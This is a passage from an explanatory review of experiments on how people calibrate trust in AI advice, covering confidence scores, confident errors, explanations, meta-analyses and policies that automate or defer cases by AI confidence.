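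Participants carried part of their estimate of how often the AI was right from one task to the next. If one person finished a task with an estimate ten points higher than another's, their estimate at the start of the next task was about three points higher.

General optimism about AI can't fully explain this pattern. People who trusted automation more did start with higher estimates, by about eight points for each point on a five-point trust scale. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate in an analysis that left out participants' own beliefs. The first task was chosen at random, so optimism can't explain that result.

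Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant, and they might reasonably have suspected that a system that fails badly at one task would fail at others. This suspicion did not help them in the experiment, because the researchers had set the three accuracies independently.

Within each task, participants learned in the right direction but slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who treats a starting belief as a number of imagined past cases, *n*₀, and averages new cases into it. After the *t*-th case the ideal change in belief is

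$$\frac{g - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where *m* is the belief before the case and *g* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60%, as if from nine past cases, should drop to 54% when the AI gets the first case wrong, since (0 − 0.60) / (9 + 1) = −0.06. Participants moved on average about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at 57%.

The researchers estimated *n*₀ for each person by asking in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. People answer such questions imprecisely, which makes the measured response look weaker than it is, so some of the apparent slowness may be measurement error. But even an ideal learner who began a ten-case task with a strong expectation would still be some way from the truth at the end.

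A ten-point increase in people's belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of their letting it answer by about 21%, and a ten-point increase in their self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%. Slow learning and carry-over would therefore both lead people to hand the wrong cases to the AI.

Confidence scores could reduce this problem if they were calibrated separately for each task. An assistant that scored its grammar corrections at 30% and its picture answers at 90% would warn users about the difference before they saw any mistakes. If its scores were accurate for pictures but much too high for grammar, people who had learned to trust them on pictures would probably trust them on grammar too. They would also be slow to stop, because they respond to each error only half as much as they ideally would.

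## Errors made with high confidence and the trust they cost

In *Learning to Trust*, the scores were distorted in the same way throughout the experiment. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) simulated an AI whose scores were trustworthy at first, became unreliable for a while, and then recovered. Five wrong answers given with high confidence made people more cautious until the experiment ended 45 questions later.

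### The betting game

Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score, and judged whether each answer was right or wrong. They bet between 0 and 10 cents on each judgment, then won or lost that amount when they learned whether the AI had been right. ChatGPT wrote the questions, which were about invented facts or lacked key information, so participants couldn't look up or work out the answers and the score was their only useful clue.

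Dhuliawala and colleagues simulated the AI. In normal operation it was right 70% of the time. Right answers got a random score between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers one between 20% and 55%. The scores averaged 57%, which was too low for an AI with 70% accuracy, although the researchers call them calibrated. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, since every answer scored above 55% was right and every answer scored below 45% was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer scored above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged 91% of them correctly.

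A control group of 39 people saw 60 normal questions. For another 30 people, questions 11 to 15 had wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%. For another 40 people, the same five questions had right answers with scores between 10% and 40%. Both of these groups then saw 45 normal questions.

The researchers used the size of the bet as their measure of trust. A bet of *b* cents on a verdict that has a chance *p* of being right earns on average

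$$b\,(2p-1)$$

Expected winnings are largest at the full 10-cent bet whenever *p* is above one half, so every cent that people held back reduced their expected winnings. The bet shows how much people trusted their own reading of the score. It is an imperfect measure of trust in the AI's answers, because a participant could stake 10 cents on the AI being wrong.

### How far trust fell and how long it stayed down

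People who had seen the five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. An analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors estimated the drop at 1.4 cents. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group.

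| Confident errors | Bet up to question 40 | Bet after question 40 | Verdicts right up to question 40 | Verdicts right after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

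The drop after a single error was not statistically significant. Bets fell no further beyond about five errors, but earnings kept falling because people who saw a longer run of errors misjudged more answers afterwards.

No group's bets moved closer to the control group's during the last 20 questions. How long recovery takes is therefore unknown, except that it takes more than 45 questions after five errors. People's verdicts did improve in the groups with five or more errors, so they relearned how to read the scores but remained reluctant to bet on them.

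A developer who monitored only the expected calibration error would have missed the problem. The paper reports 0.29% for the control group and 0.28% for the group with five confident errors. Its formulas imply values of about 0.27 and 0.26, so the percent signs are probably a mistake. The two figures are close because the AI was normally right more often than its high scores implied, so a few wrong answers at those scores brought its accuracy closer to them.

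### Hesitant right answers

Right answers with low scores also reduced people's bets, but confident errors reduced them more and so did more damage to trust. Both kinds of misleading score cost people about a cent per question in later decisions, with earnings of 4.2 cents per question after right answers with low scores and 4.0 cents after confident errors.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for chatbots. Trust fell more when a wrong answer carried a high-confidence indicator than when a right answer carried a low-confidence one. The paper suggests that cautious indicators may be preferable for people seeking information, because such people consider following bad advice worse than ignoring good advice. Such indicators would protect trust but could make decisions worse. In the experiment with city photographs, scores ten points too low reduced accuracy about as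 much as scores ten points too high.

### Does surprise explain it?

One possible explanation comes from research on how people learn from their mistakes. *Predicting as a learning strategy* describes an experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe in which students answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. Five minutes later, they remembered the corrections better for errors they had made with high confidence. The usual explanation is that such errors are more surprising and so attract more attention.

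Confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant right answers do, and surprise alone does not explain the difference. The misleading scores averaged 85% on the wrong answers and 25% on the right ones, so for someone who takes scores at face value, the prediction errors are 0.85 and 0.75, nearly the same size. Both kinds of answer make the scores look unreliable, but a confident error also suggests that the AI is less accurate, while a hesitant right answer is evidence of its accuracy.

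People may also react more strongly to failures than to successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several earlier studies in which an automated system's failure lowered trust more than a success raised it.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of surprise, errors on tasks that people find easy. In the study, 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool showed no confidence scores and failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid what the chance is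 worth to them.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were only about a cent lower after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .161) and was smaller than Anthis and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. A tool that fails on simple diagrams is strange but predictable. In the betting game, by contrast, the confident errors undermined the only clue people had for predicting the AI.

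Not all results on task difficulty agree. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reports an experiment on financial predictions in which trust after an error was slightly higher when the task was hard (66.6) than when it was easy (63.2).

The bids also fell by less than the tool's record might suggest. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write the prompts themselves, so their estimates of success also depended on their own skill.

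An AI's errors may reduce trust less when people have no answer of their own to fall back on. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of students who had just seen the AI get four questions wrong still adopted its answer to the fifth, on which they had been only about 21% confident. In the later experiment, where students felt about 95% sure, only 21% adopted the AI's answer.

Trust does not always fall when people encounter errors. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, tracked trust over 21 invented patient cases and found that it declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in another.

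### A mistake or a sensible update?

Participants in the betting game had good reason to lose trust at first. By the researchers' formulas, two or three of the first ten answers would typically have scores between 70% and 85%, and all of these would be right. Two or three of the five misleading answers, which were all wrong, would have scores in the same range. By question 16, a participant who kept count would have seen that answers with these scores were right only about half the time.

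The same count would justify much more trust later on, because answers in that range would have been right about 79% of the time by question 40 and 85% by question 60. Bets on them should have risen, but the group with five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents afterwards. An attentive participant could even have learned to distrust only scores above 85%, because those appeared only in the period with the errors.

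Participants may have feared another bad patch, since the AI had already changed once without warning. But even if one question in twelve came from a bad patch, as it did over the whole experiment, answers scored between 70% and 85% would have been right about 85% of the time. The initial loss of trust was therefore reasonable, but it seems to have lasted too long. Slow learning may partly explain the slow recovery, since Biswas and colleagues found that people change their beliefs about an AI only half as far as they should after each outcome, but it would not explain the sharp fall.

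The distrust also spread across question types. In another version of the game, 62 people saw both trivia and maths questions, with confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. This was not clearly a mistake, since participants were judging a single system, as with the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found.

### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

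Few researchers have tested ways of repairing trust. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* finds that research on the timing of errors is scarce and its results conflict, and calls for studies comparing remedies such as acknowledging, explaining or correcting an error. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, instead tried to help people judge each answer better by showing them the AI's record on similar cases.

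After ten practice profiles, the study's 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, and learned after each judgment whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles. One group had no AI. A second saw only the AI's answer, a third saw the answer after reading that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw the answer with a confidence score. A fifth saw the answer with the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals", such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

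To find similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about a person's attributes, to predict which people the AI would misclassify. People on the same branch counted as similar, and the display showed the share of them that the AI had classified correctly.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 profiles. The researchers chose four where the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both above 80%, and so misleading, and four where both were below 80%. The table shows how often a typical participant agreed with the AI, as estimated from the paper's regressions.

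| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong, figures high | AI wrong, figures low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 78.0% |
| Answer only | 93% | 84% | 62% | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 94% | 88% | 70% | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 96% | 94% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Answer and similar-case accuracy | 97% | 91% | 48% | 81.5% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people agree with it more often, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people without an AI. Confidence scores and similar-case figures both made people significantly more accurate than those without an AI, although the group without an AI took part in a separate batch and was not randomly assigned.

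*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, recommends similar-case figures to designers of medical AI. Its abstract describes them as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which the original results do not support. On the four profiles where this happened, people who saw similar-case figures followed the wrong advice significantly more often than people who saw only the AI's answer. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant.

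The experiment could not have shown that the AI's record on similar people exposes its confident errors, because the researchers chose profiles on which that record and the AI's confidence score agreed. A better test would use cases where the score is high but the record is poor. To show whether the record helps people regain trust, the test would also have to continue after a run of errors, which Behzad and colleagues' AI never had.

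## Scores compared with explanations

The similar-case figures that Behzad and colleagues tested gave people a second number to judge an answer by. Many researchers have instead tried showing people the AI's reasons. In these experiments, an explanation shows what led the AI to a particular answer, for example by highlighting phrases in a review or charting how much each attribute of a loan applicant counted. Researchers hope that the reasons for wrong answers will look wrong, so that people will catch the errors.

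An explanation should add little to a good score if the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't. If the AI is right 70% of the time on cases exactly like this one, learning which phrases led to its answer does not change the 70%. An explanation can help someone with knowledge of their own, because it shows what the AI relied on and a score does not. A loan officer might see that the AI gave great weight to an applicant's job and know that the employer has just closed. A radiologist might see that the AI responded to the same white patch that worried them, and so avoid counting it twice.

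### Adding explanations to a score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy in eight earlier studies, but that in all eight the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one of them, people working alone could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% right), the AI was right on 87%, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can improve simply by agreeing with it more often.

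The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers either judged whether 50 reviews, all of beer or all of books, were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, 84% of the book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, compared with 87%, 85% and 67% for people working alone in pilot tests.

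The main study had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each group. Participants saw each case together with the AI's answer and score, without first answering alone. After each case, they learned whether they had been right. For the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, a threshold they could not reach by always following the AI.

One group had no AI, and another saw its answer and score. The remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

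- The first kind gave the evidence for the AI's answer.
- The second kind also gave the evidence for the next most likely answer.
- The third kind, which Bansal and colleagues called adaptive, added the evidence for the next most likely answer only when the AI was less sure. For reviews, this meant a score below about 89%.

For the reviews, the evidence was phrases highlighted in the text. A program called LIME picked them by altering the text many times and estimating how much each word affected the AI's prediction. Another group saw phrases that a researcher on the team had picked by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the team wrote short arguments for the answers.

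The beer reviews produced these results:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and score | 89% |
| People who also saw the evidence for the AI's answer | 88% |

People with the AI's help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing only the answer and score. For the beer reviews, the standard error of the difference between the last two rows is about 0.8 points, so the explanation's true gain is unlikely to be more than one point.

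Replacing LIME's phrases with better, hand-picked ones in the adaptive display did not make participants more accurate either. However, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's assistance useful on beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and score.

### Help with right answers, harm with wrong ones

Showing people the evidence for the AI's answer on beer reviews and law questions made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If the evidence made people one percentage point more accurate on those 42 and five points less accurate on the other 8, each person would on average gain 0.42 correct answers and lose 0.40. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

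The result for book reviews was the opposite. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the evidence for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only the answer and score. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own. They suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions.

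As intended, the adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its score was low, but they did not make people significantly more accurate. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews with low scores, so someone who disagreed with it at random would usually be wrong. Among the 25 reviews with high scores, it made one mistake, which people would have had to find among 24 correct answers.

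### How participants said they used the score

After the task, participants described how they had used the AI, and the researchers sorted a sample of 409 of these comments. Ninety people said they had used the score, and 27% of them named a cut-off below which they were likely to distrust the AI. The cut-offs averaged 83% for beer reviews, 89% for book reviews and 90% for law questions. About the same share of people mentioned the score whether or not they had seen explanations.

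Under Li and Steyvers's ideal rule, the best cut-off for a calibrated score is a person's own chance of being right. The average cut-offs for beer and book reviews are close to people's accuracy when working alone. A cut-off of 90% is much too high for law questions, which people answered correctly about two thirds of the time. Anyone who applied it strictly would have rejected many answers that were more likely to be right than their own. But only 24 people named a cut-off across all three tasks, and they may not have followed the strategies they described.

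The comments also suggest why explanations rarely exposed mistakes. Of the 138 people who said they had used the explanations, 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster, and only 17 mentioned checking whether the AI's reasoning made sense.

### What the missing group would have shown

Everyone who had the AI's help in this study saw its score. Bansal and colleagues didn't include a group that saw only the AI's answer because they considered the answer with a score to be a stronger baseline, and earlier research suggested that scores help people decide. The study therefore measures the effect of adding explanations to a score, but not the effect of the score itself. The rise from 82% to 89% on beer reviews could be partly or entirely due to the AI's answer.

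The score could in principle account for the whole rise in accuracy. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews with higher scores. A person who followed it on those and judged the other 25 alone with 82% accuracy would get 44.5 of the 50 reviews right (89%). However, the reviews that were hard for the AI were probably harder than average for people too, so this strategy would have given a lower figure. Seeing an answer that contradicts their own may also make people reread a review, with or without a score.

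### Explanations in place of a score

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the income task with nine new participants, who saw an explanation instead of a score. They compared these nine with 18 people from the first experiment, nine of whom had seen only the AI's answer and nine the answer with a score.

The explanation was a bar chart based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that produced it. An orange bar meant that an attribute made an income above $50,000 more likely, and a blue bar meant that it made one less likely. One more bar showed the starting point for a person who was average in every way. The contributions add up to the AI's output:

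$$\text{output} = \text{starting point} + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{contribution of attribute } i$$

A careful reader could therefore estimate the AI's confidence from the chart. If the orange and blue bars almost balance, the AI's confidence is low. Suppose the bars are in log-odds and the starting point is −1.2. For one person, marriage adds 1.5 and the other attributes together subtract 0.2. The total is 0.1, so the AI predicts a high income with 52% confidence. For another person, marriage adds 1.5 and the other attributes together add another 1.5. The total is 1.8, so the AI's confidence is 86%.

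Participants do not seem to have read the chart this way. Those who saw it switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level, as did those who saw only the answer (*p* = .66 for the difference between groups). Those who saw a score switched more than those who saw the chart (*p* < .001), mostly because they followed the AI when its score was high. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and if anything was lower among those who saw the chart.

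Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning look at the longest bars and ask whether they make sense. In the invented example, marriage has the longest bar both times and is a sensible reason for predicting a high income, so the chart can look equally convincing when the AI is nearly guessing. The researchers also suggest that participants may have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it.

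Each group had only nine people, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. The result is reasonable evidence that a score changes reliance more than this particular chart does, but weak evidence that explanations have no effect on reliance, especially since Bansal and colleagues found in much larger groups that explanations made people agree with the AI more.

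A complete comparison would need four groups: one shown the answer alone, one shown the answer with a score, one shown the answer with an explanation, and one shown the answer with both. Zhang and colleagues had every group except the one shown both, with nine people in each. Bansal and colleagues had only the group shown a score and the group shown both, with about a hundred people in each.

### Averages over many experiments

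*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. A negative *g* means people with an AI did worse than the comparison.

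On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The researchers then checked whether these results depended on showing people a confidence score or an explanation, and found no significant difference for either. The preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the separate estimates:

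| What people saw | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two alone | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

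In the third column, experiments that showed a score look better by 0.17 standard deviations. If people's accuracies have a standard deviation of seven percentage points, this is a little over one point. Treating the two estimates as independent, the interval for the difference runs roughly from −0.1 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with either a useful gain or no gain.

The experiments that showed a score look slightly worse in the last column. This makes a real gain from scores less likely, because a score that improved decisions should make people look better on both measures. The mixed pattern would arise if those experiments tended to use AIs with a smaller lead over people. Such an AI helps people less, but people using it also fall less far short of its performance.

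Relative ability did matter in the meta-analysis. When people were better than the AI, the human-AI combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They conclude that researchers may wish to pay less attention to scores and explanations. The evidence is indirect, because each effect size compares people who have an AI with people or an AI working alone. Estimating the effect of a score therefore requires comparing experiments that showed one with experiments that did not, and these differ in their tasks, participants and AIs. The analysis cannot rule out that a score helps in some conditions and harms in others, as it did with the strongest and weakest of Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' three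 classifiers.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, provides a more direct comparison for explanations by pooling experiments that randomly assigned people to see an AI's advice with or without one. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). With a standard deviation of seven points, this is about 0.6 percentage points. The kind of explanation made no significant difference.

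Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups, showed a gain of 0.28, while those with a low risk showed a gain of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Haag counts any prediction without an explanation as advice alone, with or without a score, so the pooled figure combines the effect of adding an explanation to a bare answer with the effect of adding one to an answer with a score.

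### Explanations with and without feedback

Averages like these could hide a benefit that appears only when people can learn from experience. Berger and colleagues, in their article on human learning, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to look for such a benefit. The typical study had a single session, no practice and 30 cases. Only ten papers had groups that learned the right answers during the main task.

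In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11). In experiments with both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). Among experiments with explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it didn't. Among those without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

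Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. Someone who repeatedly sees highlighted phrases and then the right answer could learn what the highlights look like when the AI is wrong. Without the right answers, they can't learn this, and a plausible explanation only gives them a reason to agree with the AI.

The researchers note that the comparison is correlational, because none of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The positive estimate also comes from only 24 effect sizes. The preprint by Berger and colleagues lists ten papers with feedback, of which only four had explanations. One of the four is the study of beer reviews, book reviews and law questions. Its participants got feedback after every case and did better than the AI, but they did just as well without explanations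 as with them. An effect size from this study therefore counts in favour of explanations with feedback, even though the explanations added nothing. The study's AI was also about as accurate as people, which makes complementary performance easier to achieve.

Berger and colleagues checked for such differences by repeating the analysis with each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But adjusting for one factor at a time cannot remove every difference between so few papers. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, which is not among the ten papers, the nine people who saw explanations also had feedback after every case, and they gained nothing from the explanations.

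### Could an ideal participant have done better?

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object to how researchers interpret many of these experiments. They argue that researchers can call a decision bad only if the participant had enough information to work out a good one. A person who takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

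Hullman and colleagues' definition requires participants to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the researchers will score each combination, and enough about how the AI's output relates to the outcomes to calculate how likely each outcome is. They checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions against this standard, and 39 of the studies drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of those 39, only seven gave participants enough information in every condition. Three did so in some conditions, 25 did not, and four described their instructions too briefly to tell.

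They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, and lose 50 cents from a $10 payment whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They are told that an AI is 80% accurate, and see its prediction with "the model's confidence in its prediction", from 50% to 100%. Half also see an explanation. This group follows wrong predictions more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

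Participants in this experiment could not have known the best decision. Nobody told them how often flights are delayed, or whether the score takes into account which answer the AI gave. Suppose the AI gives 100 flights a score of 70%. It predicts 50 of them will be punctual and is right about 45, and it predicts the other 50 will be delayed and is right about 25. It is right on 70 of the 100 flights, so the score is calibrated. But when a participant sees "delayed, 70%", the prediction has only a 50% chance of being right. Hullman and colleagues would fix the experiment by making the score the chance that the particular prediction shown is right, and by telling participants that this is what it means.

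The scoring rule matters as well. In another version of the example, booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a delayed one costs a dollar. Turning down a punctual flight costs 50 cents, and turning down a delayed one earns 80 cents. If *p* is the chance of a delay, a participant should book only when

$$0.5(1-p) - p \;>\; -0.5(1-p) + 0.8p$$

The participant should take the flight only when the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If the AI predicts a punctual flight with 60% confidence, the chance of a delay is 40%, and the participant should turn the flight down. If the flight then left on time, a researcher who measured reliance by agreement with correct predictions would record the refusal as under-reliance.

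The objection does not affect comparisons between randomly assigned groups, because these do not require participants to know the best decision. Hullman and colleagues accept conclusions from such comparisons, and the main results of Zhang and colleagues and of Bansal and colleagues are of this kind. The objection applies when researchers go further and use what turned out to be correct to judge that participants relied on the AI too much or too little.

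The standard is also easier to meet with a score than with an explanation. A score can give the chance that an answer is right, if the developer has calibrated it and the instructions describe it accurately. Highlighted phrases or coloured bars do not give that chance, so participants would have to learn from examples how often answers with such explanations are right. Learning from outcome feedback is slow, because an accurate AI makes few mistakes.

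## Hiding or automating AI advice according to its confidence

A developer can use a confidence score without showing it to anyone. Software compares the score with a threshold to determine whether a person or the AI decides the case, or what advice the person sees. People then don't have to interpret the score, but the developer has to choose a good threshold.

In the mildest version, a person decides every case but sees the AI's advice only when its confidence score is above a threshold. Under automation, the AI decides the high-scoring cases without human review and defers the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this arrangement selective prediction or learning to defer. The developer must also choose whether the person deciding a deferred case sees the AI's guess.

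### Choosing a threshold from accuracy by band

Suppose a bank tests an AI on 1,000 past cases and has its staff judge the same cases, once alone and once with the AI's answer and confidence score. The table shows how many cases the AI got right and how many the staff got right each time.

| AI's score | Cases | AI alone | Staff alone | Staff with the AI's answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
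| 50–60% | 100 | 55 | 64 | 62 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65 | 68 | 69 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 150 | 144 | 152 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 170 | 152 | 164 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 380 | 340 | 364 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 768 | 811 |

The AI is more accurate than unaided staff in every band above 70%. If the bank automates the 800 cases in those bands and leaves the other 200 to unaided staff, 700 + 132 = 832 decisions will be right. Using the most accurate column in each band would raise this to 835, but staff would have to judge 400 cases instead of 200. If staff must decide every case, hiding the AI's advice when its score is below 60% raises the total only from 811 to 813.

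The bank has to compare the AI's accuracy with its staff's within each confidence band. Staff are right on 77% of all cases but only 72% of those scored between 70% and 80%, because the AI's hard cases are hard for them too. Relying on the 77% average could therefore mislead the bank into automating only scores above about 80%. With a threshold of 80% and unaided staff deciding the cases below it, 826 decisions would be right.

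A test of this size can't determine the threshold exactly. Staff accuracy in a band of 100 cases has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the bank could not tell whether its staff are really better than the AI in the 60–70% confidence band.

### A fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) compared several such policies. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without web access. It gave the probability that each statement was true, so a low probability was a confident "false". The researchers calibrated these probabilities.

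In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They were right on 73.5% of the statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful evidence of their own. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by accepting its answer.

### Predicting a policy's result

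A developer could automate any range of scores and show, hide or round the rest, which makes too many policies to test one by one. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured one curve in the first stage, *V*(*x*), which gives the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the probability *x*. They assume that this share depends only on *x*, not on the rest of the policy. When a policy hides the AI's probabilities, people see only what share of the statements they receive is true, and that share serves as *x*.

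With this curve and the distribution of the AI's probabilities, anyone can calculate the accuracy a policy should produce:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{\text{automated}} s_k \max(x_k,\, 1-x_k) \;+\; \sum_{\text{deferred}} s_k\, V(x_k)$$

Here *s*ₖ is the share of statements in group *k* and *x*ₖ is the AI's probability for that group. The AI's accuracy in that group is the larger of *x*ₖ and 1 − *x*ₖ because it gives the answer with the higher probability.

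For example, software could sort the statements into three groups and show people only each group's average probability. The paper's figures imply roughly these shares.

| Average probability shown | Share of statements | Right if the AI decides | Right if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 13% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 33% | 60% | 64% |
| 81% | 54% | 81% | 79% |

The predicted accuracy is 73% if people decide every case (0.13 × 73% + 0.33 × 64% + 0.54 × 79%). It is 75% if the AI decides the top and bottom groups and people decide the middle one (0.13 × 76% + 0.33 × 64% + 0.54 × 81%).

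The curve also implies that hiding the probabilities can make people less accurate. In a batch where half the statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%, people who see these numbers should be right on 76% of the statements, while people who see only the batch's average, about 53%, should be right on about 63%. Because the curve is lowest in the middle and bends upward on both sides, replacing the AI's probabilities with their average never improves accuracy in this calculation.

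### How the predictions held up

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three averages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
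| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The last policy was the most accurate. It automated statements with a probability below 33% or above 69% and left the rest, a little under half, to people. It was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people every probability and letting them decide, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Both gains were statistically significant. It was only 0.2 points more accurate than the policy that hid the AI's probability on the uncertain statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .44).

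Automation therefore produced nearly all of the gain. People's accuracy barely changes as the AI's probability moves between 33% and 69%, so they learn little from seeing the exact figure in that range. Even a statistical program that optimally combined the AI's probabilities with people's own estimates reached only 75.3% accuracy.

The method failed most clearly for people who saw no AI probability. They did 1.6 points better than it predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. The method assumes that people who know only that 65% of the statements are true will do as well as people who see a 65% probability on a single statement, but the second group is judging statements on which the AI is less confident. The error was small here because people's evidence overlapped only slightly with the AI's, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.20.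 It could be large where a person and an AI work from the same evidence, such as a single X-ray.

### Why people fell short of a confident AI

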